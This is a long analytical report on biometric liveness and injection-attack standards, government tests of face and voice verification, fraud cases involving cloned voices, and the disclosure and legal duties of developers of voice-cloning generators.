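ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for testing and reporting on presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or otherwise tries to interfere with the system's decision. NIST refers to the 2023 edition. The standard mainly provides common terms for reporting results. In comments to NIST, Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a security evaluation group, complained that the 2017 edition defined the metrics but gave little information on how to run the tests. A vendor's statement that a laboratory tested its product to ISO/IEC 30107-3 is therefore of little use without the error rates and the types of attack.

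The European standards body CEN completed a separate technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. The specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), applies to faces and other biometrics. It excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, so a full security assessment needs other tests. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the 2025 edition in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

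ISO is working on an international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, planned for publication in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft that will cover definitions, detection systems and test plans. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO gave the work to a joint group from its biometrics and information-security committees because injection is partly a computer-security problem. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the European Association for Biometrics expects the standard to weight attacks by complexity. Such a weighting would be more useful to a buyer than a single pass rate, because a system that stops many simple attacks may still miss a difficult one.

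A third project, described in ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, covers how to test deepfake detection in biometric systems. Certification bodies have begun testing with deepfakes without waiting for it. The change log in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows that FIDO added deepfake videos to its presentation-attack tests before it extended its certification programme to remote identity checks in April 2024.

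### What NIST's face test covered

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. The algorithms analysed ordinary photographs and videos that NIST had kept secret from the developers, but the types of attack were public, so developers could have prepared for them.

Accuracy varied widely. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm had high error rates on other types of attack. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* points out that combining algorithms helped. Ngan and colleagues did not test depth cameras, infrared light or active checks, so their results, which are three years old, apply only to software that works from a conventional image.

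### Government trials with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two trials of remote identity checks in which volunteers used real phones. DHS recruited 660 people for the liveness part of the first trial and staged more than 1,200 attacks on six active and 15 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2%, but the worst system missed 88% of them.

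Active checks were harder for genuine users. The median active system accepted them 85% of the time, and the worst only 41%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users.

The second trial, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025, set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. The results in the table come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

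| | Active systems | Passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 6 | 12 |
| Met at least the minimum for accepting genuine users | 2 | 8 |
| Met at least the minimum for detecting attacks | 3 | 1 |

The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly too many to meet the minimum.

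Paravision's product chief said the results showed that passive checks are no longer the weaker option. That is true of Paravision's system, but 11 of the 12 passive systems fell short on attacks, compared with half of the active ones. An operator can't infer a product's strength from its type. It is unclear whether the market got worse between the two trials, because the attacks and pass marks may have differed.

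The rally tested face matching separately, and resemblance clearly mattered even without generated images. The median verifier's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor belonged to the same demographic group as the target, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of 16 systems kept this rate acceptably low. One of the best, from Shufti, made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. These impostors were real people, so a liveness check that worked correctly would have accepted them.

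### The cost to genuine users

Operators can usually catch more attacks by making a liveness check stricter, but they then turn away more genuine customers. The number turned away depends on conditions the operator can't control. Howard and colleagues, who work at a SAIC laboratory and DHS, photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users.

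In the standard condition, staff guided volunteers under office lighting. The researchers also tested staff-guided capture in near darkness and automatic capture by an app in good light. They counted a system as successful if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone.

| Condition | Systems that succeeded | Average share of genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 4% |
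| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 14% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. One system rejected almost nobody in good light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. It rejected only 4% of Samsung users in low light.

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the conditions from differences between systems and phones. Low light multiplied the odds of an error by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. A typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The automatic condition also had warmer, more frontal light, so the app may not account for the whole difference.

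The study shows why an operator might loosen a liveness check after customers complain. If the check is too loose, the decision depends more on the verifier. The study did not measure how many attacks the systems missed.

### Research competitions

Academic competitions increasingly require a single model that detects both physical attacks and digitally altered or generated faces, combining a liveness check with a spoof detector. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) reports that 133 teams registered for the 2024 edition and 13 submitted code in the final stage. The organisers reran that code themselves.

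*Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) lists 14 kinds of attack in the 2025 data, ranging from prints and resin masks to face swaps and images generated from a text prompt. One of the best entries, presented in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025), had an average error rate (ACER) of 2.10%. Since this is the mean of two rates, the model could have missed between 0% and 4.2% of the attacks. An average over such different fakes is also weak evidence of how well the model detects any one kind, including faces from a generator trained for likeness.

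Good results on competition data may not hold in other conditions. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (November 2026) still calls generalisation to new conditions the central challenge. The ASVspoof results showed the same problem in voice spoof detectors.

### What the NIST guidelines require

The fourth revision of NIST's guidelines, published in July 2025, has separate rules for logging in and for enrolling new users remotely. The guidelines are written for US federal agencies' online services, though private companies can adopt them. In the table, "must" marks a NIST requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

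| | Logging in | Remote enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Must be 1 in 10,000 or better | Must be 1 in 10,000 or better |
| Genuine users the verifier rejects | Should be under 5% | Must be 1% or less |
| Liveness check | Must have one for faces, should have one for fingerprints and irises | Must have one |
| Impersonation attempts accepted (IAPAR) | Should be under 7% | Must be under 7% |
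| Origin of the data | Should check the integrity of the sensor and device | Must have controls to confirm a genuine sensor |
| Forged media | No separate rule in the biometrics section | Must analyse all submitted media |

The limit for deliberate attacks is 700 times as high as the limit for ordinary impostors. A system could meet both limits while accepting one attack in 15. The physical authenticator that NIST requires at login adds protection, as does a limit on repeated attempts. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system has an adequate liveness check, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt.

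The final login rules are stricter than an earlier draft, which FaceTec, a seller of face liveness checks, quoted in its comments to NIST. In the draft, NIST only recommended a liveness check and suggested an IAPAR limit of 15%. FaceTec asked for a mandatory check and a limit of zero. NIST made the check mandatory for faces but did not adopt the zero limit. A limit of zero would be hard to verify because no finite test can show that a system will never accept an attack.

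NIST's enrolment rules state that a biometric comparison "does not prevent" injection attacks. Liveness checks make these attacks harder, because the forged media must also pass the checks, but NIST does not consider that sufficient. Its *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends combining active and passive checks with sensor authentication, protected channels and analysis of incoming files. Providers must also document which kinds of forged media they tested and how many forgeries they missed, and make the results available to the organisations that rely on them. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

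For voice, the login rules are much shorter: operators must not use voice comparison at all.

### Why a telephone call is more exposed

NIST points out that biometric traits are not secrets and that other people can often obtain them online. These general objections to biometrics apply strongly to voices on the telephone. They apply to faces too, but a face check at a controlled camera can also measure depth, the reaction to changing light and the timing of a movement, and the device can identify itself to the server.

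On an ordinary call, a bank receives only sound. It doesn't control the caller's microphone and usually can't confirm that a microphone produced the signal. When a central server compares biometrics, NIST requires the operator to authenticate the sensor or device before capture and to protect the channel between it and the server. The public telephone network was not built to provide that authentication or protection.

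The main active check on a call is to ask the speaker to say a particular phrase, but a correct response does not show that a living person spoke. Telephone compression also makes fakes harder for spoof detectors to catch, as in ASVspoof 5.

NIST is also wary of the telephone network for other purposes. When it published the guidelines, the only authenticators it restricted were login codes sent by text message or call. Organisations that use them must offer an alternative, and NIST advises them to watch for warning signs such as a recently changed SIM card. The rule covers codes, not voices, but it reflects the same difficulty of knowing who is at the other end.

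An identity reward could therefore matter most on the telephone. If a telephone service relied only on a verifier, it would have no other check to reduce the high acceptance rates that Hong and colleagues measured for cloned voices.

Face checks have an advantage over voice checks mostly because the operator has control over the camera. That control is weaker in a web browser on an unknown laptop than in an app on a phone that can verify its own software. A voice check inside such an app could also give the operator some of the control that an ordinary call lacks, although it still could not measure depth or reflected light.

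### Documented cases and frauds that deceived people

Cloned voices have passed real telephone checks. In February 2023, Joseph Cox reported in Vice that an AI copy of his own voice had passed the voice check at Lloyds Bank. A month later, Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia reported the same result with Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service. Both journalists were accessing their own accounts and had to supply another piece of personal information as well as passing the voice check.

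In a Hong Kong criminal case, police said fraudsters had used deepfakes at least 20 times to trick face-recognition systems, CNN reported in February 2024. The fraudsters had eight stolen identity cards, which were used for 90 loan applications and 54 bank-account registrations. It is unclear how many of the applications succeeded or what liveness checks the lenders used.

These cases show that generated media can pass deployed checks, but not how often it does, because journalists have little reason to write about failed attempts and banks may not notice successful ones. The reports also don't cover how developers trained the generators, so they provide no evidence about the effect of identity rewards.

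Many of the best-known frauds deceived people rather than biometric verifiers. Kamel and colleagues cite three as proof that weaknesses in voice authentication are no longer theoretical, although in their own account no verifier authorized the payments. In 2019, a cloned voice persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000. In 2020, thieves took about $35 million in what Kamel and colleagues describe as a fraud on a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, a video call with fake colleagues cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

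The same caution applies to the €95 million that fraudsters stole from the Italian bank Fideuram. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the theft to AI impersonation, but without evidence that a biometric system accepted a fake, the loss does not count as a failure of a verifier or a liveness check. A better liveness check would not have helped if nobody had to pass one. The relevant protection against such fraud is a payment rule, such as calling the supposed sender back on a known number before transferring money.

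## What labs disclose and what duties they have when they publish

Banks and public agencies choose the checks a caller has to pass, but they don't control which generators an impersonator can obtain. That depends largely on what developers publish. Some publish a paper and a few audio samples. Others also release code, a paid service or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone to run it. Many papers also contain a misuse statement, in which the developers describe how people could use the work to do harm and how to prevent it.

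### Misuse statements in papers on identity rewards

The paper on IPRO, Alibaba's video method, closes with a paragraph on social impacts. In it, Shen and colleagues name two risks, misinformation and deepfakes of people who haven't consented. They promise to keep working on safety with legal experts, ethics experts and affected communities, but don't commit to specific measures. They also don't mention face authentication, although their reward comes from a face verifier.

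Papers on voice rewards disclose even less. The disclosure section in *FlowTTS-GRPO* covers only the use of ChatGPT and Qwen to correct the English. The "Compliance with ethical standards" section in Maslov and colleagues' paper is one sentence about using Claude to polish the text. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* and *AuK Technical Report* have no section on misuse. The omission matters most for AuK, because its developers released the code and weights.

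None of these five papers lists deceiving authentication systems as a risk. They are a small selection, and developers can also set rules elsewhere, such as in a licence or terms of use. Still, a bank's security team that read just the papers would find the verifier described only as a measure of quality.

The papers also do not identify the people whose faces and voices were used in training. Shen and colleagues collected videos from the internet and computed an embedding for every face in them. JD.com's developers describe how they cleaned "millions of hours" of audio, but not where they got it. Neither paper mentions consent. In *Position*, which calls for broader testing of speech generators, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise this lack of disclosure. They argue that vague terms such as "in-house data" make it impossible to tell whether the speakers consented, and that developers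 could face legal trouble as a result.

### Developers who did name authentication

The risk was well known before developers began using GRPO for voices. *Guided-TTS 2* (2022) presents a generator that can adapt to a new voice from ten seconds of untranscribed speech. Its developers expected people to misuse it for fraudulent phone calls or against voice-based security systems, so they did not release their code. They added that such misuse was likely anyway because the underlying technique adapts easily to new speakers.

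*VALL-E 2* (2024), Microsoft's report on a generator it says matches human speech, gives "spoofing voice identification" as its first example of misuse. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks people encounter with synthetic voices, describes attacks on speaker verification as one of the technology's earliest security problems. Fraud against people became a wider concern later, as the voices improved.

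*Crossfeed* (2026) describes a way for an audio model to improve by learning from its own outputs. Its ethics statement notes that the method "does not explicitly optimize speaker imitation", but still asks for authorisation and safeguards because the underlying model can clone voices. If the absence of such optimisation is ethically relevant, then developers who do optimise a speaker-similarity score have more to explain, although *Crossfeed* does not draw that conclusion.

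### From withheld models to open weights

Microsoft said it had no plans to give the public access to VALL-E 2. In 2023, Meta published a paper and audio samples for Voicebox but did not release the model or code. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, and gave access only to a small group of partners.

Other developers have since released strong generators openly. Seed-TTS, ByteDance's closed generator from 2024, has an average similarity score of 0.778 on its own test. AuK, which anyone can download, scores 0.795 on the same test. Alibaba's researchers had already passed Seed-TTS on the ordinary Chinese texts in June 2026 by adding reward training to an openly available generator.

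By this measure, open models took about two years to catch up with a closed one. Withholding a model can still be useful, since two years is enough time for a bank to replace a voice check if it starts promptly. But a single developer can only delay the spread of a capability that many others are working on.

A public release is also hard to undo. Microsoft published another speech generator, VibeVoice, in August 2025. It disabled the code repository the following month after finding that people had used VibeVoice in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose, but people outside Microsoft already had copies.

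Researchers have found several compromises between full release and none. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 wanted to help people build defences, so they published their recordings but not the tools that produced the fakes. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), on models that work out who is speaking in a conversation, separates its code from its cloned voices. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) uses clones of public figures to test whether forensic voice examiners can recognise fakes. *SafeSpeech* (2025) presents a tool that alters recordings so that generators can't clone the speaker.

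| Work | Open to everyone | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Recordings and most other resources | Tools and protocols for generating the fakes |
| *HEAR Who Said What* | Code, test protocols and annotations that identify nobody | Cloned voices, for approved non-commercial research only |
| *Same Speaker, Not Human* | Results | Cloned recordings and the prompts behind them |
| *SafeSpeech* | Results | The protective tool, available on request |
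| AuK | Code and weights | No restriction mentioned in the report |

The table shows that, oddly, people need written permission to protect their voices with SafeSpeech but can freely download AuK to clone a voice. SafeSpeech's developers have reason to be cautious, because someone could also use the tool to interfere with legitimate speech generation.

Wang and colleagues, the ASVspoof 5 organisers, withheld less than it might seem, because some of the generators in their database, including YourTTS, were already public. Outsiders mainly lack the means to reproduce the attacks, including the contributors' tuning. The organisers therefore withheld roughly the kind of pipeline that voice-cloning developers describe in their papers.

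### Consent rules and watermarks

Developers who offer voice cloning as a service can check what their users do. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech generator whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone who clones a voice must first state that the speaker has agreed. For the higher-quality "professional" clones, the speaker must also read a text live, and a verifier compares the live reading with the uploaded recordings. The service asks for separate consent to that comparison and doesn't store the voice embeddings.

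Here a verifier guards against cloning rather than rewarding it. Like voice authentication, the check could be fooled by a good clone reading the text, but an impostor who already has such a clone has little need for the service. The larger gap, which the developers acknowledge, is that quick clones rely on the user's word alone.

A speaker's consent to one use of a recording doesn't cover others. *HEAR Who Said What* clones voices from existing datasets and restricts access to the results because the speakers had not consented to cloning. It points out that a dataset licence does not supply that consent. *BanglaBox* (2026), a Bangla speech generator, uses recordings from speakers who agreed in writing to their use in speech-generation research. This protects the people in the training data, but not someone whose voice a user clones later.

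BanglaBox also adds a watermark, an inaudible mark in the sound that software can detect. It inherits the watermark from the generator it builds on. Alania-2 has no watermark yet, although its service labels every response as AI-generated. A watermark helps a bank only if the bank's software checks for it and the mark survives the telephone line. An impersonator can also choose a generator that doesn't add one, so a missing watermark is no evidence that speech is genuine.

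### Legal duties

The main laws on synthetic media deal with labelling and with permission to use someone's voice or likeness.

| Law | Start date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and those who use a system to make deepfakes must disclose it |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Online services must add labels that people can notice and a hidden label in the file's metadata |
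| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | 1 July 2024 | Nobody may use a person's voice commercially without permission or supply a tool whose primary purpose is unauthorised imitation |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the EU's marking rule, so their deadline depends on the final text of that amendment.

The EU AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research. It also exempts many free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50, which requires providers to mark synthetic output. A lab that publishes only a paper therefore has no marking duty, but a company that offers a finished cloning system under an open licence can have one. The duty is less clear for a release of weights alone, where whoever builds a product from them may be the provider who has to add the mark. Anyone who runs the weights privately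 could leave the mark out.

China's rules likewise apply to services rather than papers. An earlier set, in force since January 2023, requires services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited. This is similar to the statement Alania-2 requires.

State laws provide most of the protection for voices in the United States. Tennessee's law is unusual because it covers software suppliers as well as users. The developer of a general cloning model could argue that the law does not apply because the model's primary purpose is to clone voices with permission, and that an identity reward would not change that purpose. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. Existing federal rules cover particular uses. The Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024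 that its limits on automated calls apply to AI voices, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent.

Privacy law may affect the verifier as well as the generator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts processing biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying people, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry. Developers who compute embeddings for thousands of strangers could argue that they are measuring likeness, not identifying anyone. That argument is stronger under the EU rule, which depends on the purpose of the processing, than under the Illinois law, which depends on what the company collects.

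Export controls have little effect on open publication. US export rules generally don't apply to technology and software available to the public without restrictions, and the EU's rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, contain a similar exception. Private transfers don't qualify for these exceptions, but they need a licence only if the item or the recipient is subject to controls. This creates an awkward incentive to publish everything, because a developer who does so can avoid the question of whether a licence is needed.

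None of these laws requires a developer to measure how often a verifier accepts the generator's output, so a company could mark every file and obtain every consent without running that test.

### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences see work before publication, so they can ask more specific questions than lawmakers do. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers harmful uses. Under its guidance, authors should mention deepfakes if their work improves the quality of generative models, but need not do so for a generic method of training neural networks. A speaker-similarity reward is closer to the first case.

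The checklist also includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) answers "NA" and explains that "The paper poses no such risks." The paper studies speech generators that can imitate a voice from a short sample. Because the question concerns releases, "NA" could be defensible if nothing released with the paper can clone a voice. But the explanation covers the whole paper, not only its releases. The guidance is also lenient, asking for a good-faith effort and saying that many papers need no safeguards.

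The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, uses a checklist that covers whether authors have discussed the potential risks of their work. Speech conferences such as Interspeech and ICASSP seem to focus more on experiments with human subjects and on the use of AI in writing papers. The disclosures in *FlowTTS-GRPO* and by Maslov and colleagues match the speech conferences' focus. They name the chatbot that corrected the grammar, which doesn't help readers judge what an impersonator could do with the generator.

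Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to how researchers test speech generators. Standard tests measure naturalness, word accuracy, similarity and speed, but mostly don't measure whether the generated speech can deceive authentication systems. Even a conscientious author therefore has no standard figure for this to report.

### Proposed duties

Several papers suggest what developers should do. *MimicLM* (2026), which presents a model that imitates a voice from a three-second sample, calls for technical safeguards and laws against unauthorised cloning. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025), which presents a test for voice assistants that includes voice imitation, promises "safety cards" describing acceptable uses, known risks and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to misuse a system.

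| Proposal | Made by |
|---|---|
| Check that the speaker consents before cloning | *VALL-E 2*, *MimicLM*, *VoiceAssistant-Eval* |
| Add a watermark or another means of tracing the audio | *MimicLM*, *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, Yang and colleagues |
| Build a detector for the generator's speech | *VALL-E 2*, *MimicLM* |
| Disclose the source, licence and consent conditions of training data | Yang and colleagues |
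| Provide red-team tests for cloning abuse | *VoiceAssistant-Eval* |
| Report acceptance rates at an authentication threshold | None of these papers |
| Test spoof detectors before and after reward training | None of these papers |

The last two proposals would address identity rewards most directly. Yang and colleagues come close to doing so, since they name authentication spoofing as a gap in current testing. But for security, they recommend checking whether people can detect and trace synthetic speech after its release. That would help an investigator more than a bank that has to decide during a call whether a caller's voice is real.

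A useful report of acceptance rates would name the verifier and the threshold, and compare the clones with a genuine recording other than the one given to the generator. It would state the shares of genuine recordings and of clones that the verifier accepts, before and after the reward training. Without the figure for genuine recordings, readers can't tell whether the threshold is realistic. Hong and colleagues' study had this weakness.

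Such a test would cost little. Alibaba's researchers already scored clones for 2,020 ordinary Chinese test items with two verifiers, before and after training. To set a strict threshold, they would also need many comparisons between different people. Pairing 2,020 genuine recordings with one another gives

$$\frac{2020\times2019}{2}\approx 2.04\text{ million}$$

comparisons, minus any pairs from the same speaker. At a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, about 200 of them would exceed the threshold, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. The true precision would be lower than these numbers suggest, because each recording appears in many pairs. The second proposal is also cheap if the developers use existing spoof detectors, since they would only have to run the same clones through them.

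Published acceptance rates could help an impersonator choose a generator. The added risk is probably small because developers already publish rankings by similarity score. A cautious lab could give detailed results to banks and detector developers first and publish a summary later.

Labs could also share speech samples with people who build spoof detectors. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi found that retraining a detector takes hours of speech, so a few clips on a demonstration page would not be enough. A lab can easily generate that much, but it needs voices that it is allowed to share. One possible solution comes from Alania-2, whose developers release synthetic speech only in designed voices that belong to no real person. Such voices could help train a spoof detector, but they could not be used to test a verifier, because that requires a real person for comparison.

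In a staged release, a lab starts with a small group of users and widens access as it learns about problems. OpenAI's partner programme for Voice Engine was one such first stage. Staged release works only while the lab controls the model, so it has to come before any release of weights. During the staged release, the lab could run both tests and give detector developers their samples.

### The dispute over stronger duties

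The main argument for stronger duties is that the harm is foreseeable. *Guided-TTS 2* named it in 2022, and *VALL-E 2* repeated it two years later. Developers who train on a verifier's score also run the verifier throughout training, so they can hardly say they had no way to test for spoofing.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, above a certain similarity score, further increases make little difference to listeners. A developer who keeps raising the score could therefore help more clones pass a strict threshold while barely benefiting users. None of the papers makes this argument, and Alibaba's listening test is some evidence against it, because listeners preferred the timbre of the reward-trained voices.

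One could argue against these duties that verifiers are already public, so an impersonator can train against one whatever the labs do. None of the papers makes this argument, but the ASVspoof 5 organisers made the same assumption about what attackers can obtain. The availability of verifiers is a good reason not to expect much from secrecy, but it is a weak argument against reporting results, because a bank still needs to know how well the generators in circulation perform against a verifier like its own.

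A second objection is that likeness is the whole purpose of voice cloning, and that responsibility lies with those who misuse it. *MimicLM* calls the technology "neutral" and says its effects depend on deployment and regulation. But it also asks for consent checks and watermarks, and warns against treating the model's technical shortcomings as protection. Its position is therefore compatible with duties for developers. A legitimate purpose can justify the work, but it doesn't make the risk less predictable.

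Supporters of voice cloning also point to people who have lost their voice. *V2C* (2021), a paper on dubbing films with cloned voices, mentions this use, and *SafeSpeech* makes an allowance for disabled people who need synthetic speech. A closer likeness benefits these users, and consent is simple because the user is also the speaker. But a badly designed duty could exclude them. Alania-2's professional clones require a live reading, which someone who can no longer speak can't provide. None of the papers discusses this conflict. A service could solve it by accepting other proof, such as identity documents.

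AuK's developers say they released their model to support reproducibility and further research. Releasing a model also makes it easier for defenders to retrain their detectors. Labs could provide much of this help by publishing samples instead of the model, although defenders would then depend on the lab to choose varied texts, voices and recording conditions.

Yang and colleagues answer two objections to their own proposals. The first is that extra tests would complicate evaluation, especially in industry. They expect this burden to be temporary because new measures usually settle into a common standard. The second is that strict data rules could hold back languages with few available recordings. They accept this limitation and suggest practical forms of transparency in response. BanglaBox gives some support to their view, because its developers worked with limited data and still obtained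 written consent and kept the watermark. The developers believe the benefits of their system "substantially outweigh" the risks if people use it responsibly, but they report no measurements of either.

The objections are strongest against rules that would restrict identity rewards themselves, because ordinary training can produce similar gains. A duty to report acceptance rates would avoid this problem if it applied to every cloning system, regardless of training method.

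### Whether institutions should stop using voice authentication

Some people would place the main duty on the institutions that use voices to verify identity. When OpenAI presented Voice Engine in 2024, it recommended phasing out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had fully defeated this form of authentication and said he was alarmed that some financial institutions still accepted it. NIST's login rules already prohibit voice comparison.

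Altman has an interest in the matter, since OpenAI sells speech generation and he co-founded a company that verifies people by their irises. But the evidence about telephone checks supports the recommendation. A bank can't wait for every developer to adopt safeguards, and it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation to stop accepting a voice as sufficient proof.

It remains unclear what developers owe a bank's customers while the bank replaces its voice check. Replacement takes time, and customers are at risk until it is finished. Developers could shorten that period by publishing acceptance rates, which would give the bank's security staff a concrete reason to act.

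Consent checks and detection would still matter even if every bank stopped using voice authentication, because cloned voices also deceive people. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, two forensic examiners detected 94% of fully synthetic English sentences from YourTTS, a 2022 generator, but only 65% of those from a 2024 ElevenLabs system. Two examiners are too few for a general conclusion, but most people who answer a call from a supposed relative have neither the examiners' training nor a recording to examine.
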